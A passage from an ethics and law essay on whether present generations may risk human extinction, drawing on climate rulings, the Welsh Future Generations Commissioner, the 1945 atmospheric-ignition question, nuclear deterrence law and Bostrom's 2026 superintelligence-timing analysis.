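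The judges used a carbon budget to show how severe those restrictions might be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit under different limits on warming. A German expert advisory council used those estimates to calculate a national share, based on Germany's 1.1 per cent of the world's population. For a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, the share was 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which roughly 6.2 gigatonnes would be carbon dioxide, since it makes up about 88 per cent of Germany's emissions. About half a gigatonne would remain, which would barely last another year at the rate expected for 2031. The calculation left out international flights and shipping.

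The court treated these figures as inexact. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could move the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, and the whole budget for 1.5°C was only 420 gigatonnes from 2018. The judges therefore did not find that the Act allowed Germany to emit too much, but they did find that it created a serious risk of harsh restrictions after 2030, which the complainants called an "emergency stop", and that parliament had done too little to reduce that risk. The court said the Act had an "advance interference-like effect" on later freedom. The yearly limits up to 2030 stayed in force, but parliament had until the end of 2022 to make proper provision for later years.

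### Whose rights the court protected

In its ruling on climate change, the German Constitutional Court held that unborn people and future generations do not have fundamental rights that anyone can assert. The complainants were asserting their own rights. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but the court called this duty "objective", meaning that it binds the state without giving any particular person a right to enforce it. Schmidl, in *No more procrastination on climate change, says German Constitutional Court*, incorrectly reports that the complainants accused Germany of violating the fundamental rights of future generations and that the court agreed.

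| Who | Claim about protection from climate change | Claim about freedom after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people in Germany | Lost | Won |
| 15 people in Bangladesh and Nepal | Lost | Could not bring it |
| Two environmental associations | Did not make it | Could not bring it |
| Unborn people | Had no rights to assert | Had no rights to assert |

The objective duty still has some effect, because once a living person shows that a law threatens her own freedom, the court also checks whether the law complies with Article 20a. A judge can therefore consider the interests of unborn people, but only in a case that a living person brings to defend her own rights. The associations tried to sue as "advocates of nature", and the court replied that the constitution does not provide for this.

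The people in Bangladesh and Nepal could not claim a loss of freedom because German restrictions would never apply to them. This reasoning resembles the all-subjected principle, although the court was deciding who could sue rather than who should have had a vote. The judges did not decide whether Germany had a duty to protect these people from climate change, but held that it had done enough to meet any such duty.

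The court also avoided the non-identity problem, because a girl who was ten in 2021 will be the same person at twenty, whatever climate policy does to the identities of people born after her. Anyone who wanted to give rights to the unborn would have to address the problem. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes one way to do so, which is to give future people rights as members of a type (human beings) and not as particular individuals. Dana could then object to Depletion on behalf of whoever lives in 400 years, even though she owes her existence to it. This approach would not help if humanity died out, because there would be no future members of the type whose rights the living could violate.

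Part of the German reasoning does apply to extinction. The complainants did not have to wait until 2031 to sue, because by then it might be too late for a court to help them. The judges said that a law can already violate people's rights by setting off a course of events that nobody can later correct. A living person challenging a risk of extinction could make the same argument more strongly, because nobody could sue after extinction.

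But she would be defending her own life and freedom. The court objected to the Act because one generation might use up most of the budget and leave its successors a drastic burden. If there were no successors, nobody would bear that burden. The order therefore supports the complaint that some living people have no right to gamble with the lives of others. It offers much less support to someone who objects to a unanimous choice to die out.

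### The International Court of Justice on future generations

In March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate "for present and future generations". It also asked about the legal consequences for people in those generations when states cause significant harm. The court answered on 23 July 2025 in its *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025).

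Many of the participating states and organisations had appealed to intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations. They understood it in different ways, but the court called its relevance to climate obligations "undisputable". It cited the United Nations climate convention, under which states should protect the climate for the benefit of present and future generations. The court treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting and applying other legal rules, which is much weaker than a right that future people, or someone acting for them, could enforce. It explained that equity in general helps judges reach a fair result within the law but does not allow them to replace the law.

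The main obligations in the opinion concern how states behave now. Under customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, each state must try to prevent significant harm to the environment. The court drew partly on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons to show that this duty extends to global problems. A state has to use all the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. The court said the standard of care for the climate is "stringent".

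A duty of care of this kind fits extinction awkwardly. It makes sense to excuse a state that did everything it reasonably could and still failed to prevent a flood. But if a state ran an experiment that killed everyone, the fact that it had taken every possible precaution would hardly show that it had been entitled to run the experiment.

The ICJ's climate advisory opinion is not legally binding, although The Good Lobby's *A turning point for climate action and the protection of future generations* says it is considered authoritative. However, the court found that existing treaties and customary law already bind states to prevent foreseeable climate harm, as Winzer and Adolph (2025) explain in *What the ICJ’s historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice*. Other judges have begun to discuss the opinion, and Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025) added some of those judges'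 decisions to *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* when they updated their textbook in August 2026.

While the case was in progress, Lawrence and Reder (2025) argued that the court should define intergenerational equity in terms of the human rights of future generations. They thought the court's legitimacy, including its legitimacy in the future, depended on promoting justice between generations. Concern for future legitimacy gives judges a reason to care what people in 2100 will think of them, but no reason to care about a decision that would end humanity, because nobody would be left to judge the court.

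### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

A court has to wait for somebody to sue, but Wales has an official who can object while ministers are still deciding. After the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act became law in 2015, the Welsh Government appointed Sophie Howe as the first Future Generations Commissioner. The law made her the "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs" and gave her the job of getting public bodies to think further ahead. She could publish reports, carry out reviews and press ministers to explain themselves, but she could not overrule them. According to TransportXtra's *Relief road not the only transport issue on*, her office received £1.4 million a year, far too little to cover her whole remit.

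The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales chose to focus on, among other things, a plan for a new 14-mile motorway around Newport to relieve the M4. She called it "a short-term, 20th century solution" and argued that it did not fit the Act, which defines a prosperous Wales as a low-carbon society that respects environmental limits. During the public inquiry into the road, she said that ministers were misinterpreting their own law. She did not rule out a review of her own, but would wait for the inquiry to end (BBC News, *M4 relief road could end up in courts, Labour AM says*). The government rejected her criticism, and its closing submission to the inquiry called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*).

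The inquiry sat for 83 days and concluded that the road was worth the money, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in June 2019. In *Societal change in Wales*, Fisher calls Howe's intervention a major factor in the decision. It was probably not the only factor, since the estimated cost had risen to £1.4 billion and people had been arguing about the scheme for almost thirty years.

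Howe won the argument about the road but still disagreed with the government about what the Act required, and arranged a meeting to discuss it. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) describes their differences in interpretation as fundamental. Two years later the government froze new road building but exempted some schemes, and the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2021) wrote to ask ministers why.

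Howe was defending people she could not identify. Building the motorway would even have changed which people were born, but this does not seem to have made her job any harder. She could still say that whoever lived there would need clean air. However, the law describes her job as protecting the ability of future generations to meet their needs, and if there were no future generations, there would be no unmet needs for her to point to.

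### Democratic trusteeship

Howe had to decide what later people would need, and she might have been wrong. In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) proposes a more limited task. He thinks democracies suffer from "presentism", a bias in their laws towards people alive now. People prefer benefits that arrive soon, representatives respond to that preference, and politicians want results before their terms end. Many democracies also favour the old over the young, because there are more older voters.

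Thompson thinks the living should respond to this bias by acting as trustees of the democratic process, which he calls democratic trusteeship. They should try to make sure that later citizens have real control over their collective decisions. He does not think the living can correct the bias by working out what later people will want, because nobody can be sure, for example, that people in 2300 will care about national parks. But those people will need some way of deciding together what they do care about.

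He describes two versions. The first adapts Locke's rule that a person may take land for himself if he leaves "enough and as good" for others, and requires each generation to leave its successors at least as much capacity for self-government as it has. The second, more demanding version requires each generation to give later ones as much control as it can without starting to lose control of its own decisions. Either version would rule out a law that no later majority could change, unless later majorities needed the restriction to make competent decisions themselves.

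Neither version requires the living to know which individuals will exist, and Thompson counts this as an advantage. The non-identity problem is one of his reasons for doubting that representatives can act for particular future people. But he also assumes that there will be a democratic state with citizens. If everyone now alive chose to have no children, there would be no successors with less control than people today have, so a trustee of the first kind would have no grounds to object.

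Thompson can be read more broadly. He says that the living should protect the democratic process "over time", and they would fail to protect it if it ended because no people were left. On that reading, the trustee looks after democracy itself, much as Frick thinks people should look after humanity. Thompson does not argue for this. He comes closest when he suggests that representation should really be for "something like the value of human flourishing in the future", but he adds that ordinary political representation does not fit such an abstract value.

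Thompson also asks who the trustees should be. One proposal is to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of the future, who could delay laws. He objects that these representatives could never answer to the people they represent, and that any method of electing them interferes with the equal votes of people alive now. He prefers a body outside parliament, modeled partly on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who defended ordinary citizens who were otherwise unrepresented. At the height of their power, the tribunes could veto laws and force the legislature to consider their own proposals. A modern equivalent might be an independent commission of experts, or an assembly of citizens chosen more or less at random, like the one that considered electoral reform in British Columbia. The commission would have more expertise, but the assembly's members would be more like the people they represented.

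### Permitting a risk and forbidding one

Howe could only advise, whereas a tribune could veto a decision. A separate question is whether a court or a trustee could ever authorise a government to risk human extinction.

Courts allow governments to take serious risks. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a temperature goal that it knew might prove too weak, and the carbon budget it relied on carried a one-in-three chance of more warming than the council was aiming for. But a court that rejects a complaint finds only that the government has not broken the law, so the government's authority to act has to come from somewhere else. The court held that parliament itself must decide how much Germany may emit, because parliament debates in public and the opposition can respond. Ministers could not make the decision and then ask parliament to approve it. If emission limits require a public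 decision by parliament, a decision that might end humanity surely requires at least that, and no national parliament has authority over the rest of the world.

A trustee seems better placed to say yes, because guardians often accept risks for the people in their care. Suppose a child has a disease that will probably kill her, and an operation would cure it but carries a 5 per cent risk of death. Her parents may agree to the operation. The child who might die is the same child who stands to gain, and her parents could reasonably think the risk is worth taking for her sake.

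Suppose that a government wants to try a technology that would make all later lives somewhat better, but has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity first. If the trustee acts only for the people who will actually exist, she should always agree. They exist only if the gamble succeeds, so every one of them has a better life and none of them is harmed by the risk. She should agree just as readily if the chance of extinction were 95 per cent, so she would give no protection against gambles of this kind.

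The trustee might instead act for everyone who could exist. That would give her a reason to refuse the gamble, but also to object to almost any other decision, including both building the Newport motorway and cancelling it.

She could avoid both results by serving a purpose, such as the survival of humanity or of self-government, instead of a set of people. Similarly, English law allows a charitable trust to relieve poverty without naming anyone who is poor. A trustee for humanity's survival could weigh one risk to that survival against another. But she would need a reason to think humanity ought to survive, and people who accept the No Complainants Claim would say this reason gives nobody a complaint.

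The trustee would also get her authority from the living, who would appoint her, as the Welsh Government appointed Howe. If they have no right to gamble with the existence of later people, they cannot give her that right by calling her a trustee. Emmelhainz argues in *Intergenerational Legitimacy* that decisions which ignore their effects on future generations are at least partly illegitimate, and that bringing in experts to represent those generations makes democracy more complete. That is a good reason to consult a trustee before taking a risk, but it does not show that her agreement would be enough to justify it.

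Giving an official for future generations the power to forbid risky projects is easier to justify than giving her the power to approve them. If she blocks a project, later people can usually reconsider it, but nobody can if she allows it and it ends humanity. Her veto would still restrict people alive today, but they could grant it by an ordinary democratic vote and take it away if she abused it.

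Sometimes, though, blocking a risky action is more dangerous than allowing it. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the earth and killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing the same disaster. A trustee for the unborn ought to allow the attempt, because blocking it would leave humanity in much greater danger. It is hard to see who could reasonably complain, since the attempt makes the living more likely to survive and later people more likely to exist. If the same one-in-a-hundred risk would bring only cheaper electricity, the living would be risking humanity's future as well as their own lives, and the trustee has no authority to accept that risk for the unborn.

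## Nuclear weapons: the test of 1945 and the court opinion of 1996

In July 1942, a few physicists working on the American atomic bomb had to consider a risk to all of humanity. J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a group of theorists in Berkeley, California, and *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They were discussing whether a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms, could set off a far more powerful fusion bomb, which would join light ones. Teller pointed out that either bomb would produce more intense heat than anyone had ever created on earth. If the heat made nitrogen in the air fuse, and each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, a single test might burn the whole atmosphere. Hydrogen in the oceans might react in the same way.

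### Who knew and who decided

Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date the visit to the summer of 1942. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates it to July 1943, but the earlier date fits better because Teller had raised the problem in Berkeley in 1942. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The two men decided to continue work on the bomb while the theorists studied the danger. In his 1956 memoir, Compton wrote that they had agreed never to make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

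Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, and that further calculations soon persuaded Teller as well. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists were relying on theory.

Because of wartime secrecy, no outside physicist checked the calculations. Inside the project, the question had become a joke by the time of the first test, Trinity, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The night before, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, which annoyed General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. James Conant, a senior science administrator, was so stunned by the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had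 caught fire. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later wrote that he knew of no evidence that the scientists had told America's civilian leaders about the question.

Hitler did hear about a similar risk. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit, and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was unhappy at the thought of ruling a "glowing star", though he sometimes joked about it. Germany gave the bomb low priority because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this risk.

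Nobody asked the other 2.3 billion or so people then alive. Ord thinks it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide whether the checking had been thorough enough. In 1942, the scientists could have replied that giving up would not remove the danger, because a German test could also ignite the air. They could no longer say this by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945.

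### What the physicists calculated

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a classified report in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the test with releases of AI systems. He treats the report's doubts as something the project knew about and ignored in 1945. The physicists had done earlier calculations during the war, but nobody could have read this report before the test.

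An ordinary fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than the heat escapes. In their calculation, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the same comparison for air at different temperatures.

1. They estimated how much energy nitrogen fusion would release each second. They assumed that each fusion gave off 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought it could, and that all of this energy stayed where the reaction took place.
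2. They had no measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet. In their most pessimistic version, they assumed fusion whenever two nuclei touched, and ignored the electrical repulsion that usually keeps them apart.
3. They calculated how quickly the air would lose energy. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which mostly escape because air is transparent to them.
4. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain, and called the result the safety factor. A fire could spread only if this fell below one.

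Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that the safety factor stayed above one at every temperature they considered. Its lowest value was 1.6, so the air would lose 16 units of energy for every 10 it gained. This minimum occurred at more than a hundred billion degrees, and they added that in a fireball large enough to get that hot, collisions between light and electrons would drain away still more energy. Wiescher and Langanke say that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

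They nevertheless stated their result cautiously. According to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no self-sustaining chain of reactions was "likely to be started". They ended by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and in their last sentence they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

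In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. They found that fusion was less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed. For security reasons, their superiors did not tell them directly the purpose of the measurements. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that no explosion could ignite the air, and that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the sea contains.

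Bethe was right about the physics. Whether the scientists were entitled to go ahead with the test depends on what they had reason to believe in July 1945, when they had a strong theoretical argument but no measurements. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, was uneasy even after Trinity. In March 1946, before the first underwater test, he wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

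### Three chances in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a Sunday newspaper supplement that Compton had decided the project would go ahead only if the chance that a bomb would destroy the world was less than three in a million. The scientists' estimate supposedly met this condition.

There are good reasons to doubt the story. Ball wonders in *Nautilus* how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of her quotations repeat his memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. After the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* repeated her account in 1975, Bethe wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Compton's memoir also gives a stricter condition than Buck's account does, a firm conclusion that ignition could not happen.

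It is also unclear what the figure would mean. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss, and a safety factor of 1.6 is not a probability. Someone may have offered three in a million as a rough expression of confidence, or Compton may have used it to say how sure he wanted to be. Nobody had measured a risk of that size, so the figure is more useful as an example of how to think about a small risk to everyone than as a measurement.

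Three in a million multiplied by 2.3 billion people is 6,900 expected deaths. This is an average over many imagined repetitions of the test, since in any single test either everyone would die from ignition or no one would. The number is small compared with the deaths in the Second World War, which killed roughly 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. At that rate, a test that shortened the war by more than about six hours would have prevented more deaths than the 6,900 expected from ignition. The risk to each person was also small. Someone with a one per cent chance of dying in the next year runs a three-in-a-million risk in less than three hours.

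Those who accept this kind of calculation say that it treats everyone's death as equally important and makes people face risks they would rather ignore. But it leaves out whether humanity could end, which seems to matter. Suppose that a food additive gave each of 2.3 billion people a separate three-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths would be the same as for the test, which could have ended humanity. With the additive, though, about 6,900 people would almost certainly die and humanity would go on.

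The calculation can include this difference by counting the people who would otherwise have lived later. Using Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 30 billion lives, far more than the test could have saved by ending the war. On the strong person-affecting view, those future lives add nothing to the loss, and the total remains 6,900. The two totals differ by a factor of more than four million, so the dispute about future people affects the result far more than the exact size of the risk does.

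Others distrust such calculations when the probabilities are tiny. Häggström gives a similar example, in which a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this deserves very serious weight, but he will not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone. He worries that the reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice. Some estimates of humanity's future are so large that even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström thinks he runs a greater risk than that of setting off a global catastrophe every time he crosses a street, and nobody could live by a rule that made crossing the street a moral outrage.

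Ignoring very small probabilities isn't a satisfactory answer either. Suppose a government disregards any chance of extinction below one in 100,000. It could take a separate three-in-a-million gamble every day without breaking its rule, and after a thousand years the chance that it had ended humanity would be about two in three.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Some of the distrust arises simply because people who calculate very small risks sometimes make mistakes. An estimate of the risk should therefore consider both the chance of ignition if the physicists' argument is sound and the chance that the argument is flawed and ignition is possible.

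Ord says that for a risk like this, people should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in the calculation. Suppose the physicists' calculation had a 1 per cent chance of such an error, and that if they had made one, the chance of ignition was also 1 per cent. Both numbers are invented, but with them, the possibility of error alone would have meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of ignition.

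| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of ignition in this case | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 99% | 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |
| The argument is seriously flawed | 1% | 1 in 100 | 100 in a million |
| Total | | | About 103 in a million |

The expected number of deaths rises from 6,900 to about 237,000, and nearly all of the increase comes from the chance of a mistake. Even if the physicists had calculated a risk of one in a billion, the total risk would still be about 100 in a million. To reduce it, they would have needed more reason to trust the calculation, such as measurements or an independent check.

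Physicists at the same laboratory did make a serious mistake nine years later. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a fusion bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) says in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Ord gives the expected yield as 5 megatons, and press reports from 1954, collected in Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, give 4 to 6. The bomb contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers thought only the lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, and more than doubled the yield. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

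Nielsen is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen. Ord doubts that the wartime scientists brought the risk of igniting the atmosphere under control, because the designers of Castle Bravo spent longer on their calculation, knew more about fusion, and still got it wrong.

The comparison with Castle Bravo is a little unfair to Konopinski, Marvin and Teller. The Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield, so an error could go either way. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were testing whether ignition was possible even on very pessimistic assumptions, and later measurements showed that they had overestimated the danger. But pessimistic assumptions don't protect against a reaction that nobody has thought of, which is what went wrong at Castle Bravo. Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 calculation also left out the neutrons from a fission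 bomb, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This had nothing to do with ignition, but nobody could have known in advance that every omission would be harmless.

Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to study the problem independently. These would have been sensible precautions against error, but they would have done less to address whether the project had the authority to take the risk. A second team at Los Alamos would still have been accepting it for people who knew nothing about the project.

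### The opinion of 1996

Since 1945, the main danger from nuclear weapons has been war. In December 1994, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court gave its advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, on 8 July 1996.

The judges said that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons "in either space or time", and that the weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's whole ecosystem. They also called the use of these weapons "a serious danger to future generations", because radiation could damage the future environment and food supply and cause genetic defects and illness in later people.

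Those are harms to people who will exist. The court did not say whether anyone would have a complaint if a nuclear war meant that nobody was born afterwards, although destroying all civilisation would surely be worse than damaging its food supply. Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote in a dissenting opinion that the rights of future generations were already part of international law, but the court did not say this.

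By eleven votes to three, the judges found that no rule of international law banned nuclear weapons completely. In the most disputed part of the opinion, the court said that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But it said it could not "conclude definitively" whether this was still true in an extreme case of self-defence, when the survival of a state was at stake.

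The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with his casting vote. The seven who voted against it had differing reasons, so the tie was not a split between supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. Three of them thought the paragraph too lenient, because they believed nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. Another, Judge Rosalyn Higgins, thought the court should not have left the main question unanswered.

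Bedjaoui insisted in a separate declaration that by leaving the question open, the court had not taken a step towards recognising nuclear weapons as lawful. He also warned that a state that used them to save itself might endanger all of humanity, because the fighting could escalate, and that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above humanity's without hesitation. But he had voted for a paragraph that mentioned only the survival of the state.

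### Whether part of humanity may risk the whole

People may usually defend themselves, but there are limits on how much danger they may impose on others. If a man attacks a passenger on a ferry, she may hit him with an oar. She may not sink the ferry, even if he will certainly kill her otherwise, because the other passengers have done nothing to her. A state that starts a nuclear war to save itself puts people in Peru and New Zealand in the same position as the other passengers.

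A state's survival is also different from the survival of its citizens. A conquered country may lose its government and its freedom, often with terrible loss of life, while most of its people live on, and their grandchildren may win the country back. Compton applied this view to an extreme case when he spoke of accepting slavery under the Nazis, though this was easier to say in Michigan than it would have been under Nazi occupation in Warsaw.

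Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that countries keep the weapons to avoid having to use them. If each side knows that the other can retaliate, neither will attack, and the threat may also prevent large conventional wars. On this account, deterrence is risky but less dangerous than the alternative, like the attempt to deflect an asteroid.

A simple calculation can make nuclear deterrence look attractive. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a one-in-five chance, over a century, of a war between great powers that killed 50 million people. That is 10 million expected deaths. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent such a war but create a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is 8 million expected deaths, slightly fewer than without the weapons. If the calculation also includes the future people who would never be born because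 of extinction, deterrence comes out far worse.

Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war over the next century is also one in a thousand, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books. This figure covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He estimates that the explosions and fires of a full-scale war would kill about 250 million people. He thinks even a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight and crops fail, would probably leave survivors in places such as New Zealand. By his estimate, nuclear war is less likely to end humanity than many people assume, but the risk is still hundreds of times higher than Buck's three in a million.

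Jonathan Schell rejected any trade between the safety of a state and the survival of humanity. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he argued that nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make the earth uninhabitable. The theory behind that prediction has not held up, as The New York Review of Books points out, but his moral argument depends only on there being a real chance of extinction. He thought that because humanity is so young, its extinction would be "a death in the cradle". He argued that if nuclear war might cause extinction, people have no right to gamble on it, however good the odds, because nobody would get another chance after losing.

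He also found deterrence incoherent because it tries to prevent extinction by threatening to cause it. For the threat to work, a government must convince its enemies that it would retaliate even after their missiles had landed. Retaliation would then be both pointless and monstrous, because it could no longer prevent the attack and would only kill more people and make extinction more likely.

A defender of deterrence can answer that it needs only a reasonable fear of retaliation, and that the world has avoided nuclear war since 1945. That record is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because if a failure had killed everyone, no one would be here to observe it. Luck may also have helped, as the false alarms that Petrov and Arkhipov faced suggest.

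Schell's claim that people may never gamble with extinction is too broad. If any chance of extinction is unacceptable, disarmament may be unacceptable too, because a state that gives up its weapons may tempt a rival into a war that gets out of control. The claim cannot help a government choose when every option carries some risk, so the government would have to compare the risks and accept the uncertainty involved.

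Schell's objection is stronger if it concerns authority. An asteroid that could end humanity threatens everyone, so everyone stands to benefit from an attempt to deflect it. Deterrence mainly protects the states that practise it and their allies, but it endangers everybody. The citizens of a nuclear state might vote to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of their own deaths in return for protection from conquest, but they can't accept that risk for Peruvians, who have no say in the arrangement and may gain little from it.

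Nuclear states acting together could remove much of the danger that each of them describes as unavoidable, though each may well be right that disarming alone would not make people in a non-nuclear country such as Peru safer. In 1996, the judges of the International Court of Justice divided evenly over the use of nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake, but they agreed unanimously that states have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

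## Bostrom's 2026 case for accepting a high AI risk for the sake of people alive today

Nick Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, could provide a cure for ageing. Such a cure would be worth as much to people in Peru as to people in the United States, whereas Peru gains little from the nuclear weapons that endanger it. But superintelligence might also kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much of that risk would be worth taking for the sake of people alive today, and finds that it would often be worth taking a great deal.

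### Surgery and roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made. He imagines a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation may kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. She has to compare the two options because refusing the operation is also a gamble.

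The fatal condition in the analogy stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

That reply uses "everyone" in two senses. Everyone now alive will die if nobody builds superintelligence, but their descendants will carry on, which they can't do if somebody builds it and it kills everyone. A patient's death doesn't determine whether other people will ever exist, so the surgery analogy leaves out the difference between extinction and eight billion separate deaths.

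Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and postpones the impersonal perspective. His perspective is narrower than the strong person-affecting view, which also counts people who will be born whatever anyone decides. He also sets aside several "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

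In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version he posted for online discussion, Bostrom adds that the impersonal analysis "might never get done". In the working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if somebody built superintelligence reasonably soon, but in the online version he calls this only "plausible".

Readers have still treated the paper as a recommendation. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, praised the paper for endorsing his cause, and the critic Émile Torres called it abhorrent.

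### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

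Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of universal death, for example, life expectancy would be 140 years, more than three times what it is without a launch. Nine times out of ten, though, nobody would live another day.

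The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. If the yearly risk stays constant, the expected number of years left is 1 divided by that risk. Launching is then better for the average person if

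*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The table gives the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves harder to treat than Bostrom hopes. Even then, the average person would gain from a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of killing everybody.

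Some readers have called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom considers it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to age. The limit does not depend heavily on the exact figure. It would still be about 94 per cent if a successful launch had only an even chance of bringing the long lives and otherwise changed nothing.

The assumption that everyone would benefit matters more. Suppose that only one person in twenty received the treatment and the rest lived as they do now. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 108 years, so on Bostrom's formula a risk of up to 63 per cent would be worth taking, even though nineteen people in twenty would be risking their lives with no gain in life expectancy. Bostrom notes that some countries and developers might gain more than others, but does not examine the question in the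 paper.

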